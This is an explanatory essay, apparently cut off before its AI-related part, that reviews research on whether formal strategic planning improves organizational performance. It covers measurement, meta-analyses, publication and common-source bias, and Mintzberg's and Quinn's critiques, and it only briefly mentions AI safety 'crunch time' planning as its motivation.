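# Does formal strategic planning improve organizational performance? The evidence, and what it says about planning for an AI crunch period

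## What formal strategic planning is and how its effect is measured

Formal strategic planning is a systematic, usually written process in which managers analyse their organization and its surroundings, set goals, and choose strategies and plans to reach them. Since about 1970, management researchers have tested whether organizations that plan this way perform better than those that do not. The question matters in practice because planning takes up much of managers' time and many are unhappy with the results. *Strategic Planning Research* (Wolf and Floyd, 2013), a review of 117 journal articles, counts planning among the most widely used management tools but cites a large 2006 survey in which only 11% of managers said they were satisfied with the results. Some people who work on AI safety now want to plan for "crunch time", a possible short period before transformative AI (AI that changes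 society on the scale of the industrial revolution) in which unusually many important decisions would have to be made. One example is the 2021 LessWrong forum post *How do we prepare for final crunch time*.

Managers' satisfaction with planning is a poor guide to whether it works, because they can like or dislike a process regardless of whether it helps them. Researchers therefore measure how much organizations plan and how well they perform, then test whether the two are correlated.

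### The planning cycle

Definitions of strategic planning differ mainly in wording, and Wolf and Floyd found that most describe a stepwise approach to developing strategy. Schendel and Hofer's 1979 list of steps runs from a mission statement through long-term goals, analysis of the environment and strategy formulation to implementation and control. In 1982, Armstrong stressed that the process must be explicit, with a stated way of settling the firm's long-range objectives, procedures for generating and comparing alternatives, and a system for monitoring results. Wolf and Floyd's own definition adds that the organization repeats the process periodically.

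Suppose a company of 150 people makes laboratory scales and sells nearly all of them to schools. In September its managers restate the mission, which is accurate weighing at a low price. They then look outside the company and find that school budgets are flat, two importers have cut their prices, and pharmacies are replacing old equipment. Inside the company, they find a very good calibration workshop, a thin sales force and dependence on one distributor who buys a third of the output. They set a goal of earning 40% of revenue from pharmacies within three years. They list three ways to reach it (buy a small pharmacy supplier, hire a sales team, or sell through an established wholesaler), estimate the cost and risk of each, and decide to use the wholesaler for two years and then hire a sales team. They record the decision in a document with tasks, names, dates and budgets. The engineers are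 to obtain the pharmacy certificate by March, and the sales director is to sign the wholesaler by June. Every quarter the managers compare progress with the document and adjust the work or the plan, and the next September they repeat the whole process.

Companies that do no strategic planning may still have several pieces of this cycle. A budget allots next year's money, and the scale maker could produce one by adding 3% to last year's figures without thinking about pharmacies. A forecast estimates what will happen, such as how many scales schools will buy, and involves no choice. A target of 10% growth is a goal with no analysis behind it and no way to reach it. But the distinction is not sharp, as Ketokivi and Castañer, whom Wolf and Floyd cite, count budgeting and the yearly assessment of performance goals as strategic planning activities.

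Wolf and Floyd left two related topics out of their review. One is scenario planning, in which people work through several possible futures. Planners often use it, but researchers who write about it rarely mention strategic planning. The other is strategic decision making in general, because many strategic decisions result from office politics or circumstance rather than planning. If the scale maker had started selling to pharmacies because one salesman kept accepting their orders, its strategy would have been emergent rather than deliberate, meaning that it was a pattern nobody intended beforehand.

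The measured effect depends on how much of the planning cycle a researcher includes. If a questionnaire also covers implementation and monitoring, a company scores high partly because it carries out its decisions. Some of the link with performance then comes from good execution, and a company that copied only the September meetings would not get that benefit.

### How researchers score planning and performance

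The crudest measure of planning sorts organizations into planners and non-planners, for instance by whether they have a written long-range plan. This puts the scale maker in the same category as a company that paid a consultant for a plan and never read it.

Questionnaires can measure formality in finer grades. A manager typically answers questions about whether the company has a mission statement, what kind of environmental analysis it performs, how far formal goals and action plans govern what people do, and whether it keeps schedules and other planning documents. The answers add up to a formality score. Some researchers also score comprehensiveness, which is how exhaustively an organization gathers information and compares options before it decides, and participation, which is how widely people outside top management take part. A founder who works through every step of a formal planning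 process alone would score high on formality and very low on participation, so George, Desmidt and De Moyer (2016) treated the two as separate elements in their study of public organizations.

In practice, researchers use these labels more loosely. Wolf and Floyd report that researchers have used "comprehensiveness", "sophistication" and "completeness" for closely related features of planning that are similar to formality. In *A measurement model of strategic planning*, Boyd and Reuning-Elliott (1998) reviewed earlier work and found little consistency in how researchers had defined or measured planning, and often crude measurement. They concluded that these problems substantially limit comparison across studies. To address them, they built a measure from several indicators and validated it in two independent samples.

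Researchers measure performance in several ways. Most of the studies from the 1980s and early 1990s used financial figures such as profitability. These do not depend on anyone's opinion of the planning, but normal profits differ between industries, and a charity or a government agency has none to report. Growth figures are easy to obtain, but a company can grow by taking losses. Survival is hard to dispute, but researchers have to wait years to observe it, and a sample of companies that exist today leaves out the ones that failed. Managers' own ratings ("how well did you do compared with your competitors?") work in any industry, but researchers have to trust the managers.

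Effectiveness, or how far an organization achieves its own goals, is the measure that suits public bodies and charities best. It is also the measure most closely tied to planning, so it needs some care. An organization without a plan may have no clear goals to achieve, and one with a plan can set goals it would have reached anyway.

Some researchers measure the success of the planning system rather than the performance of the organization. Venkatraman and Ramanujam (1987), in *Planning System Success*, used data on 202 planning units to score planning systems on how much their capabilities had improved and how far they had met key planning objectives. A planning system can score well on both measures while the company loses money, so these results are only indirect evidence on whether planning improves performance.

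### Correlation, and how to read it

Most of this research summarizes its results as a correlation (r), a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. To compute it, a researcher converts each organization's planning score to the number of standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) it lies above or below the average, and does the same for performance. The researcher then multiplies the two numbers for each organization and averages the products. Organizations that are above average on both measures, or below average on both, have positive products, which raise r. The same calculation works when planning has only two values, "planner" and "non-planner".

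The statistician Jacob Cohen set the convention that a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) point out in *Common language effect size for correlations* that these labels mean little to a layperson. Two translations make correlations easier to understand.

The first is to square r, which gives the share of the variance in performance (the differences between organizations) that a straight-line prediction from the planning scores accounts for. At r = 0.30 the share is 9%, and the other 91% goes with everything else, including products, people, luck and measurement error. Statisticians call the 9% variance "explained", but this doesn't mean that planning caused it. Prosperous companies can afford a planning staff, and that would also produce a positive r.

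The second translation goes back to Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*. If both measures follow the bell-shaped normal distribution (and jointly so), the chance that an organization in the upper half on planning is also in the upper half on performance is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula follows from geometry. Let X be planning, Z everything unrelated to planning, and Y = rX + √(1 − r²)·Z performance, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Because X and Z are independent and normal, the point (X, Z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Organizations with above-median planning occupy half of all directions, an angle of π. Within that half, those with above-median performance occupy a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing the second angle by the first gives the chance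 that an organization with above-median planning also has above-median performance, which is 50% at r = 0 and 100% at r = 1.

Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, tabulates the chances for a range of correlations. These are the ones that matter here, with r² beside them:

| r | r² | Chance that an above-median planner is also an above-median performer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 56% |
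| 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% |

At r = 0.30, about 60 of every 100 organizations that score above the median on planning also perform above the median, compared with about 40 of every 100 that score below it. This gap of 20 in 100 and the 9 per cent of variance explained describe the same data, although the gap sounds worth having and the variance figure sounds negligible. The percentages assume a normal distribution, so they are approximate for real organizations, whose profits and growth rates tend to include a few extreme values that such a distribution would not produce.

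Random error in the scores makes r smaller than the true correlation. If 70% of the variation in planning scores and 80% of the variation in performance scores is real and the rest is random error, a true correlation of 0.30 will be measured as about 0.22. Crude yes-or-no measures of planning therefore tend to make any relation look weaker than it is.

### Pooling many studies

A single study of 50 companies gives only an imprecise estimate of r. If the true value is 0.20, such a sample could easily give anything from about −0.08 to 0.45. A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of many earlier studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe its two stages in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical evidence. The analyst first puts every study's result into the same form, here r, and then takes a weighted average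 in which more precise studies count for more.

How much more depends on an assumption. Take two invented studies, one of 50 companies with r = 0.40 and one of 400 companies with r = 0.10. In a fixed-effect analysis the analyst usually assumes that both estimate one and the same true correlation. The large study then gets over eight times the weight of the small one, and the average comes to about 0.13. In a random-effects analysis the analyst assumes that the true correlation itself differs from study to study, because the companies, countries and questionnaires differ, and looks for the average of those true values. Each study is then one draw from a spread of true values, and even a very large study is informative about only one of them. If that spread has a standard deviation of about 0.17, the large study gets only about one and a half times the weight of the small one, and the average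 rises to about 0.22. (Both calculations use Fisher's transformation, a standard rescaling of r.)

This variation between true effects, beyond what sampling error would produce, is called heterogeneity. Analysts often report it as I², the percentage of the variability in the results that comes from heterogeneity rather than chance. By the handbook's rough guide for medical trials, 75% or more is considerable. Heterogeneity can be high even when the confidence interval around the average is narrow, though readers often take a narrow interval to mean that it is low. For example, if forty large studies had an average r of 0.20 and the same standard deviation of 0.17, the confidence interval for the average would run from about 0.15 to 0.25, while the true correlations in individual settings would run from about −0.13 to 0.53. Someone who wants to know what to expect in one particular organization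 needs the second range, because the first shows only whether planning goes with better performance on average.

Analysts try to explain such a spread with moderators, which are conditions that make an effect larger or smaller. They compare subgroups of studies, such as those of small firms and those of large ones, or run a meta-regression, which predicts each study's r from features such as firm size. If analysts test enough features, some will fit by chance, and Deeks and colleagues trust only the comparisons that the analyst specified before seeing the results. A moderator can also be a feature of the research, such as who filled in the questionnaire.

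### Biases that raise the average

Common-source bias is the inflation of r that results when the same respondents rate both planning and performance. Suppose the managing director of the scale company answers the questions about both. After a good year, the director may rate both more highly just from being in a good mood. The director may also remember more planning than took place, believing that well-run companies plan, and may give matching answers to seem consistent.

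Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023), in *Common Method Bias*, estimated the size of the effect from 233 correlations in 59 published meta-analyses, mostly about matters such as job attitudes and leadership. Where both measures were of desirable things, as planning and performance would be, correlations from a single source averaged about 1.65 times those from different sources. At that ratio, an r of 0.30 would drop to about 0.18. But it would be a mistake to divide every planning study's correlation by 1.65. The ratio varied from about 1.1 to 2.2 across the middle of the range, and Podsakoff and colleagues note that a shared method can also lower a correlation and that other methodologists think the problem is exaggerated. Part of the gap may also exist because a second rater knows less about the matter, which would make the different-source correlations too low.

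Common method bias is still a concern in this literature. Elbanna (2008), in *Planning and participation as determinants of strategic planning effectiveness*, used 87 questionnaires from private firms in Egypt to relate planning practice to planning effectiveness, and warned that this bias limits what can be inferred from the result. A cleaner design takes the planning score from managers and the performance figure from audited accounts.

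Publication bias affects which studies appear in print, because journals publish statistically significant results more readily than null ones. Small studies reach significance only with large correlations. A study of 30 companies needs an r of about 0.36, while a study of 400 needs only about 0.10. If small studies that find weaker correlations go unpublished, the published ones overstate the relation. Analysts check for this with a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. Imprecise studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so a shortage on one side suggests bias. Random-effects averages give small studies more weight than fixed-effect averages do, so publication bias distorts them more. In the two-study example above, the study of 50 companies is the less trustworthy one, and it moved the average from 0.13 to 0.22.

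## The case that planning pays, and what the meta-analyses found

### Why advocates expect planning to help

Advocates of formal planning give four reasons it should improve performance, one of which is fit. Kenneth Andrews and other teachers at Harvard Business School held that a company does well when its abilities match the demands of its surroundings. Managers should therefore list the company's strengths and weaknesses, list the opportunities and threats outside it (an exercise now known as SWOT analysis), and look for a strategy that connects the two lists. The scale maker from the previous section has a very good calibration workshop, but its customers' budgets are flat, so it should look for buyers who will pay for accuracy.

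Planning may also improve performance by making choices more systematic. The policy theorist Yehezkel Dror argued that people decide better by thorough analysis than by gut feeling. Armstrong (1982), in *The value of formal planning for strategic decisions*, suggested that company managers who compare alternatives explicitly will probably find some that are better than their current way of working, and that managers who have prepared for a change in the company's environment can respond in an orderly way when it comes.

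The third reason comes from Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory in psychology, which holds that concrete goals direct effort and money to what matters most and let employees know the priorities. George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, treat formal planning as one procedure that puts all three ideas into practice.

Advocates also expect planning to improve coordination. A department that plans alone can improve its own results while hurting the company. Igor Ansoff's *Corporate Strategy* (1965) gave managers checklists and flow charts for including every important factor in one plan. Armstrong expected planning to be more useful where production, finance and marketing are complex, because these functions have to be coordinated.

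Some advocates of planning promised a lot. John Argenti, a British planning consultant, wrote in 1969 that profits should begin to respond within a year. George Steiner wrote the same year that, other things being equal, "comprehensive corporate planning will bring much better results than if it is not done". Sheehan, Thain and Spencer reviewed this literature for the Canadian government in *The Relationships of Long Range Strategic Planning to Firm Size* (1975) and noted that Steiner offered no evidence on costs and benefits.

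Armstrong looked for evidence on each step of the planning process and found most of it on goals. In one field experiment, explicit objectives raised productivity and reduced absenteeism in 20 pulpwood logging operations. In another company, technicians with specific objectives did better than technicians told to do their best. He found much less on choosing a strategy. In one experiment, experts rated the quality of plans for health agencies higher when the plans came from a systematic procedure than when they came from informal planning, but nobody reported what happened when the agencies carried them out. Armstrong found no evaluations of the elaborate techniques that companies used to generate strategies.

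Most of this research concerned individuals and small groups. *Planning and performance in teams*, a later meta-analysis of 33 samples with 1,885 teams, also reports a positive correlation between planning and performance, of 0.31. But a logging crew with a daily target only has to reach a goal that somebody else has chosen. The managers of a company have to choose the goal themselves, and a clear, challenging goal will make things worse if it is the wrong one. We therefore need separate evidence on whether planning improves the performance of whole organizations.

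### The first tests

Sheehan and colleagues found one test from the 1960s, Mohamed Najjar's 1966 doctoral thesis on small manufacturers. Najjar correlated four measures of planning with managers' satisfaction with their profits and their sales growth. All eight correlations were low and negative, and none was statistically significant.

Thune and House (1970), in *Where long-range planning pays off*, compared 17 companies that planned formally with 19 that did not, matched by industry and sales, from 1958 to 1965. The formal planners did significantly better on all five economic measures. Armstrong's table of results, which separates the industries, shows that planners were significantly ahead among drug, chemical and machinery makers (nine planners and nine non-planners), but that there was no difference among food, oil and steel companies (eight planners and ten non-planners).

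David Herold and colleagues then followed some of the drug and chemical companies for another four years and found that the planners had increased their lead. By then mergers and acquisitions had cut the sample to five pairs, and the lead was not statistically significant.

Sheehan and colleagues objected to how Thune and House chose their companies. Thune and House used 19 of the 21 informal planners in the original sample but only 17 of the 71 formal planners, so the result depended heavily on which 17 they chose. Those 17 may not represent formal planners in general, though nothing suggests that Thune and House chose them for their success.

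Also in 1970, Ansoff and several colleagues compared the acquisitions of 22 American companies that planned with those of 40 that did not. The planners were ahead on every financial measure. Fulmer and Rue (1974) studied 386 companies, more than ten times as many as Thune and House. *An Investigation of the Relationship Between Formal Planning and Simulation Team Performance* (Curran and Hornaday, 1989) describes how Fulmer and Rue sorted the companies into four groups, from those with no planning to those with formal objectives and three-year plans, and compared the groups on 60 financial measures. The only consistent result was that non-planners did better in service industries. Planners had a slight lead among makers of durable goods, while non-planners had a slight lead among makers of non-durable goods. Armstrong tested these differences, including the one in services, and found that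 none was significant.

Sheehan and colleagues used a 1968 survey to score planning at 43 large Canadian companies, then measured each company's growth up to 1971. Companies that planned more grew more slowly afterwards, perhaps because managers who expect slow growth turn to planning.

### Armstrong's tally

By the early 1980s, Armstrong had collected every published field study that compared formal with informal planning. The 12 studies contained 15 comparisons. Formal planning did better in ten, five of them significantly, informal planning did better in two, and three were ties. If planning made no difference, each of the 12 untied comparisons would be equally likely to go either way, and formal planning would come out ahead in ten or more only about 2% of the time.

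But the tally depends partly on how Armstrong scored a few studies. Kallman and Shapiro studied 298 trucking companies and called the industry "a case against planning" in their title. Armstrong, who had further data from Kallman's dissertation, scored the study as a win for planning. Kudla found that planning had no effect on the stock returns of large American companies, then reported in a second article that it reduced financial risk. Armstrong scored that as a win too. If both studies count as ties, planning leads by eight to two. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that favorable to planning 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because Herold's companies were also in Thune and House's study.

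Armstrong tested whether researchers' belief in planning had biased their findings. He rated the studies on six criteria of sound method, such as a control group and random assignment, and the average score was 1.5 out of 6. If bias explained the result, the weakest studies should have been the most favourable. Instead, all six of the better studies were uniformly positive, compared with three of the six poorer ones. This is some reassurance, though even the better studies scored only 2 or 3.

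Gordon Greenley's 1986 review of nine studies of manufacturers was less favourable, with five studies supporting planning and four not. Armstrong (1991), in *Strategic Planning Improves Manufacturing Performance*, replied that three of the four were ties and that the fourth, Kudla's, favoured planning, though Greenley had rated it a tie without explaining why. Armstrong updated his own count to 20 studies in favour of planning, 5 ties and 3 against. Reviewers commonly leave ties out of such counts, as Armstrong did, but he conceded that they weaken the case, and a manager deciding whether to plan would want to know about them.

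A tally also gives a trivial advantage the same weight as a large one. For the size of the relation, researchers turned to meta-analysis.

### The first meta-analyses

Boyd (1991), in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, pooled 29 samples covering 2,496 organizations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. Many of the studies had measured planning badly, so he thought the true relationship was stronger. Capon, Farley and Hulbert (1994), in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, described Boyd's overall effect as "at best extremely weak".

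Capon and colleagues also pointed out that Boyd had left out their own large study. They had drawn a random sample of 155 manufacturers from the Fortune 500, of which 113 took part. Interviewers spent one to two hours in each company, and the questionnaires contained more than 500 items on planning alone.

One question was the usual one of whether the company regularly developed a formal corporate plan. Seventy companies said yes and 43 said no, and the two groups earned about the same return on capital. Based on this question alone, the study would have been another null result.

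Raters then sorted the companies by what their plans contained. A plan counted as strategic if it dealt with how to allocate resources over the long term, and as financial if it mostly projected trends and set budgets. The raters also separated companies with a real plan for the whole corporation from those that planned only in their divisions. Several companies that had answered yes did not qualify as corporate planners.

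| Type of planning | Companies | Mean return on capital, 1977–81 | Variation in return around its trend | Still independent in 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate strategic | 24 | 12.0% | 0.89 | 67% |
| Division strategic | 37 | 11.2% | 1.54 | 70% |
| Corporate financial | 33 | 10.5% | 1.93 | 39% |
| Division financial | 11 | 9.2% | 1.92 | 55% |
| No long-term planning | 7 | 13.2% | 2.03 | 29% |

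Among companies that planned, returns fell in the order that Capon and colleagues had predicted, and the strategic planners earned over one percentage point more than the financial planners. The seven non-planners had the highest average return, but removing a single very profitable company lowers it to 10.4%. Capon and colleagues wrote that strategic planning appeared to double a company's chance of long-term survival. The table supports something a little weaker. About 69% of the strategic planners were still independent in 1991, against about 41% of all the others, which is a ratio of 1.7. (A company that another firm bought at a good price also counts as not surviving.)

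In the same companies, therefore, planning shows no relation to performance when managers report whether they plan, but a small relation when trained raters assess the planning. That supports Boyd's suspicion that crude measures hide part of the relation. But the raters' categories reflected Capon and colleagues' own ideas about good planning. When a statistical procedure formed the categories instead, the results were similar but weaker. Capon and colleagues concluded that strategic planning can improve performance but is not necessary for it.

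Miller and Cardinal (1994), in *Strategic-Planning and Firm Performance*, used 26 published studies to test whether differences in research method, or in the companies and their circumstances, explained why the studies disagreed. Companies that planned more tended to perform better overall, and differences in method accounted for most of the inconsistency. The circumstances that earlier researchers had thought important made little difference.

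A meta-analysis by Schwenk and Shrader (1993) found planning beneficial for small firms. *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, a later meta-analysis by Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010), found the same, though the benefit varied with the firm's age and the surrounding culture.

### How large and how variable the relation is

For their meta-analysis, George, Walker and Monster searched an index of journal articles in August 2017 for "strategic planning" in the title or abstract and found 919 articles. Of these, 139 also mentioned performance in the abstract, and 28 of those 139 had usable figures. Three more articles found through citations brought the total to 31, with 87 correlations. The samples ranged from 14 to 1,815 organizations. Sixteen articles covered private organizations, ten covered public ones and five covered both.

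About 71% of the articles printed a table of correlations. For the rest, George, Walker and Monster worked back from the regression results with the formula

r = √(t² / (t² + df)),

where t is a regression coefficient divided by its standard error and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of organizations minus the number of coefficients. A t of 2.5 with 100 degrees of freedom gives an r of 0.24. This is a partial correlation, which means that the regression has already held other variables constant. The average therefore mixes two slightly different quantities.

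The random-effects average was 0.229 (95% confidence interval 0.186 to 0.271) on Fisher's scale, where values this small are almost the same as r. In the terms of the previous section, about 57 of every 100 organizations that plan more than the median would perform above the median, compared with 43 of every 100 that plan less. Planning accounts for about 5% of the variance in performance.

That is the average across settings. The heterogeneity was very high, with an I² of 91.6%. The variance of the true effects, called tau², was 0.032, so their standard deviation is about 0.18. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within

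0.229 ± 1.96 × √0.032,

or from about −0.12 to 0.58. The upper end corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.52. On the same assumption, the true correlation would be negative in about one setting in ten and above 0.30 in about one in three.

George, Walker and Monster conclude that the evidence does not support the opposition to planning. They took the critics to predict that planning has no effect, or a negative one, across all organizations, and the average correlation is evidence against that. It is not evidence against the narrower claim that planning harms some organizations. The range of correlations is consistent with that claim, although a correlation, whether negative or positive, does not prove that planning changed performance.

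The 87 correlations are also not independent, because each article contributed about three on average, and one contributed nine. If a researcher correlates the planning scores of the same 50 companies with their profits, their growth and their managers' ratings, any peculiarity of those companies affects all three results. Treating such correlations as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. As a check, George, Walker and Monster averaged the correlations within each study and pooled the 31 averages. The mean rose slightly, to 0.255, and the confidence interval became nearly twice as wide, with limits of 0.177 and 0.333. Tau² also rose, to 0.041, which widened the range of true effects to between about −0.14 and 0.65. Both methods support a positive average, but the range of true effects is only a rough estimate.

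### What the choice of measures does

Like Miller and Cardinal, George, Walker and Monster looked for the sources of this variation. Their meta-regression starts from a baseline type of study and estimates how much the correlation changes when a study differs from it. In their baseline, researchers measured how formal the planning was, measured performance as effectiveness (how far the organization achieved its goals), and took both from the same source. The baseline organizations were private and American. The predicted correlation for such a study was 0.417, nearly twice the overall average. These are the changes for other measures:

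| Difference from the baseline study | Change in correlation | 95% interval | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning measured as comprehensiveness | −0.011 | −0.102 to 0.080 | No |
| Planning measured as participation | −0.129 | −0.247 to −0.010 | Yes |
| Performance measured as efficiency | −0.357 | −0.612 to −0.102 | Yes |
| Performance measured as outcomes for society | −0.199 | −0.446 to 0.047 | No |
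| Performance measured as responsiveness to clients | −0.061 | −0.402 to 0.280 | No |
| Performance measured as finances | −0.141 | −0.350 to 0.068 | No |
| Performance measured in several ways together | −0.150 | −0.348 to 0.049 | No |
| Several data sources instead of one | −0.164 | −0.293 to −0.035 | Yes |

Adding the changes to the baseline gives the prediction for any combination. A study of formal planning and effectiveness that uses several data sources should find about 0.417 − 0.164 = 0.25. If it measures financial performance instead of effectiveness, it should find about 0.25 − 0.14 = 0.11. In the baseline study, 63 of every 100 above-median planners would be above-median performers. That number falls to 58 with several sources and to 54 if the study also measures financial performance, close to the 50 expected by chance.

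The drop from 0.417 to 0.25 is significant and looks like common-source bias. Its size is also about what research on other subjects would predict. The first figure is about 1.65 times the second, the same ratio that Podsakoff and colleagues found between single-source and different-source correlations for desirable qualities. Part of this match must be luck, because nine articles with several data sources are too few to expect one so close.

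The further drop to 0.11 is much less certain, because the financial coefficient is not significant. Even if 0.25 were exactly right, the interval for that coefficient would allow a figure anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.32 in place of 0.11. Studies with financial results and several data sources might find no relation, or one as strong as the overall average. Financial performance was nevertheless the most common measure, appearing in 15 of the 31 articles, and the one most early advocates had in mind.

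Only efficiency has a significantly weaker relation to planning than effectiveness does. Its predicted relation is 0.06 when studies use a single data source and slightly below zero when they use several. George, Walker and Monster find this plausible, since planning takes time and money and is meant to help an organization reach its goals. They advise managers not to plan in the hope of becoming more efficient. The strong result for effectiveness may also partly reflect planners setting themselves easy goals.

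Comprehensiveness correlated with performance about as strongly as formality did. Participation, which only seven articles measured, had a weaker correlation. This surprised George, Walker and Monster, because theories of stakeholder participation had predicted a benefit. They suggest that participation may change how well the rest of the planning process works, which a direct correlation with performance would miss.

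Differences between public and private organizations, and between American and other organizations, were small and not significant. The regression estimated 12 such differences from 31 studies. If none were real and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant nearly half the time, but three would be significant only about 2% of the time. The significant results are therefore probably not all due to chance, though any one of them could be.

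### Missing studies and noisy measures

George, Walker and Monster included only articles in peer-reviewed journals, and Armstrong also excluded unpublished work. Neither review could therefore include a thesis like Najjar's, which contained eight negative correlations.

George, Walker and Monster ran two tests for publication bias, and only one was significant. Begg's test, which compares the studies' ranking by precision with their ranking by result, gave a z of 1.88, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Egger's test, which fits a line to the results to check whether less precise studies find larger effects, gave a highly significant bias coefficient of 2.651. That coefficient implies that a study of 50 organizations would find a correlation about 0.25 higher than a study of 400.

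Neither test is reliable here. Both work best when studies are independent and estimate similar effects, but these correlations came in clusters and varied enormously. Small studies may also differ from large ones for reasons other than publication bias, for instance because researchers measured planning more carefully in them. Many points fell outside the limits of the funnel plot. George, Walker and Monster thought this might indicate publication bias, but heterogeneity this high (I² above 90%) would scatter the points in the same way. They conclude that readers cannot neglect publication bias, but add that its effect in other fields has usually been small.

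An earlier meta-analysis suggests a bigger effect. *Thirty-five years of strategic planning and firm performance research* (2006), a conference paper, pooled 74 effect sizes from 39 studies with 5,223 firms and found that planners outperformed non-planners by 0.257 standard deviations. It then applied trim and fill, a method that finds the small, favourable studies with no counterpart on the other side of the funnel plot, adds an invented mirror image of each, and recalculates the average. This reduced the difference to 0.109. For groups of equal size, r drops from about 0.13 to about 0.05. The abstract gives an interval from −0.235 to 0.242 around the lower figure, which looks like a misprint because 0.109 is far from the middle. A lower end of −0.025 would fit, and either interval includes zero.

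Trim and fill estimates the missing studies by assuming symmetry, so 0.109 shows how fragile the average is and shouldn't replace it. Still, this literature is not a strong basis for telling managers that planning works, because plausible missing studies could remove over half of the effect.

Noisy measurement, by contrast, shrinks the observed correlation. *Meta‐analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (Hamann, Halw and Guenther, 2023) pooled 183 independent samples, including 84 that no earlier meta-analysis had used, and corrected for two kinds of noise. These were random error in the scores and dichotomization, which means splitting a graded quantity into two classes such as "planner" and "non-planner". If planning and performance are both normally distributed, a split at the median reduces the correlation to about 80% of its true value, so that 0.30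 becomes 0.24. If a researcher counts only the top tenth as planners, it falls to about 59%, or 0.18. The correction reverses this by dividing the observed correlation by the same fraction.

Corrected averages are therefore higher than uncorrected ones like 0.229, so the two aren't directly comparable. The correction also enlarges any bias in the correlation. If managers in a good mood inflated both scores, dividing by the fraction increases the effect of that inflation too.

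Hamann and colleagues found that planning correlates with performance and that the correlation is stable over time and across types of planning. The correlation varied with circumstances such as the organization's size and industry, and some of those differences depended on how researchers measured planning and performance.

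## The case against long-range planning: strategy that emerges from action

The studies in the previous section compare how much organizations plan with how well they perform, but they don't examine where the organizations' strategies came from. Critics of planning start with the origins of strategy. The best known of these critics, Henry Mintzberg, a management professor at McGill University, reconstructed what organizations had done over several decades, compared it with what their leaders had intended, and concluded that formal planning is rarely the source of a strategy.

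### Intended, deliberate, unrealized and emergent strategy

Mintzberg (1978), in *Patterns in Strategy Formation*, defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". A company that chooses low prices year after year has a low-price strategy, even if nobody wrote it down. This definition separates the strategy managers intended from the one the organization realized. Deliberate strategy is the part of the intended strategy that the organization carries out, and unrealized strategy is the part it doesn't. Emergent strategy is a pattern in the organization's actions that nobody intended.

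All four can occur in one company. The managers of the scale maker intended to earn 40% of revenue from pharmacies within three years, at first through a wholesaler and later through their own sales team. Suppose three years later pharmacies bring in 30% of revenue, all of it through the wholesaler. Selling to pharmacies through a wholesaler is a deliberate strategy. Selling to them through the company's own sales team is an unrealized one, because the managers never hired the team. During those years, a jeweller also asked the calibration workshop to service a scale from another manufacturer, the foreman agreed, and other jewellers heard about it. The company now earns a quarter of its revenue from servicing scales it didn't make. This strategy is emergent, since no manager decided to build a service business.

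If the managers notice the service business and put it in their next plan, it becomes a deliberate strategy. A researcher who read only that plan would wrongly conclude that planning had produced the business.

In the second part of *Rethinking Strategic Planning* (1994), Mintzberg calls a pattern emergent if it formed without conscious intention "of the senior management at least". The foreman meant to take each of those jobs, but the pattern still counts as emergent if senior managers didn't intend it. The term therefore covers lucky accidents as well as projects that someone lower down had thought through carefully.

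Few real strategies are purely deliberate or purely emergent. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent*, placed the strategies they found along a continuum and named eight types. The table lists them roughly from most deliberate to most emergent.

| Type of strategy | Where the pattern comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Planned | Leaders state precise intentions and enforce them with budgets and controls |
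| Entrepreneurial | One leader follows a personal vision and can change it at will |
| Ideological | Members share a belief strongly enough to act on it without orders |
| Umbrella | Leaders set broad limits, and other people decide within them |
| Process | Leaders control hiring, structure and procedures, and other people decide the content |
| Unconnected | One unit follows its own pattern, with or without the leaders' approval |
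| Consensus | People adjust to one another until their actions converge |
| Imposed | Outsiders or events force the pattern on the organization |

The evidence for these types comes from long case histories. Mintzberg's first two covered the carmaker Volkswagenwerk from 1934 to 1974 and the United States government in Vietnam from 1950 to 1973. According to *Tracking Strategies*, most of the later histories covered three or four decades, and one a century and a half. *Articles*, Mintzberg's annotated list of his publications, includes histories of Air Canada, the textile maker Dominion Textile and McGill University.

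These histories can show that an organization acted consistently without a plan, which a questionnaire about planning can't. But there are only a few, and the researchers looked for patterns afterwards, when it is easy to see one that isn't there. If a company tossed a coin every year to decide whether to invest at home or abroad, it would have a one in four chance of choosing the same place at least four years in a row within six years, and a historian could easily mistake that run for a strategy.

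### Logical incrementalism

In the 1970s James Brian Quinn, a professor at Dartmouth College, interviewed executives of large companies about how they had made major strategic changes. The executives had a general direction in mind but few details. They took a small step, saw what happened and used the result to choose the next one. Quinn called this logical incrementalism, first in a 1978 article and then in his book *Strategies for Change* (1980). The process was logical in that the executives chose each step for a purpose, whereas nobody at the top directs a purely emergent strategy.

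Quinn thought executives had good reasons to work this way. The decisions that make up a strategy, such as an acquisition, a new product or a reorganization, have to be made at different times, and the information needed for them arrives at different times too. Announcing a complete plan early also gives everyone who would lose from it something to attack. Executives who commit later keep more options open and have time to win people over. Mintzberg quotes Quinn on building "awareness about new options" and then broadening support until there is a consensus.

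Running a trial before a full launch can turn an expected loss into an expected gain. Suppose a full launch into pharmacies costs the scale maker $1 million and brings in $1.8 million if pharmacists like the scales and nothing if they don't, with even odds. Launching immediately loses $100,000 on average. If the managers first spend $100,000 on a trial that reliably shows whether pharmacists will buy, they can launch only in the good case, and the company gains $300,000 on average after paying for the trial.

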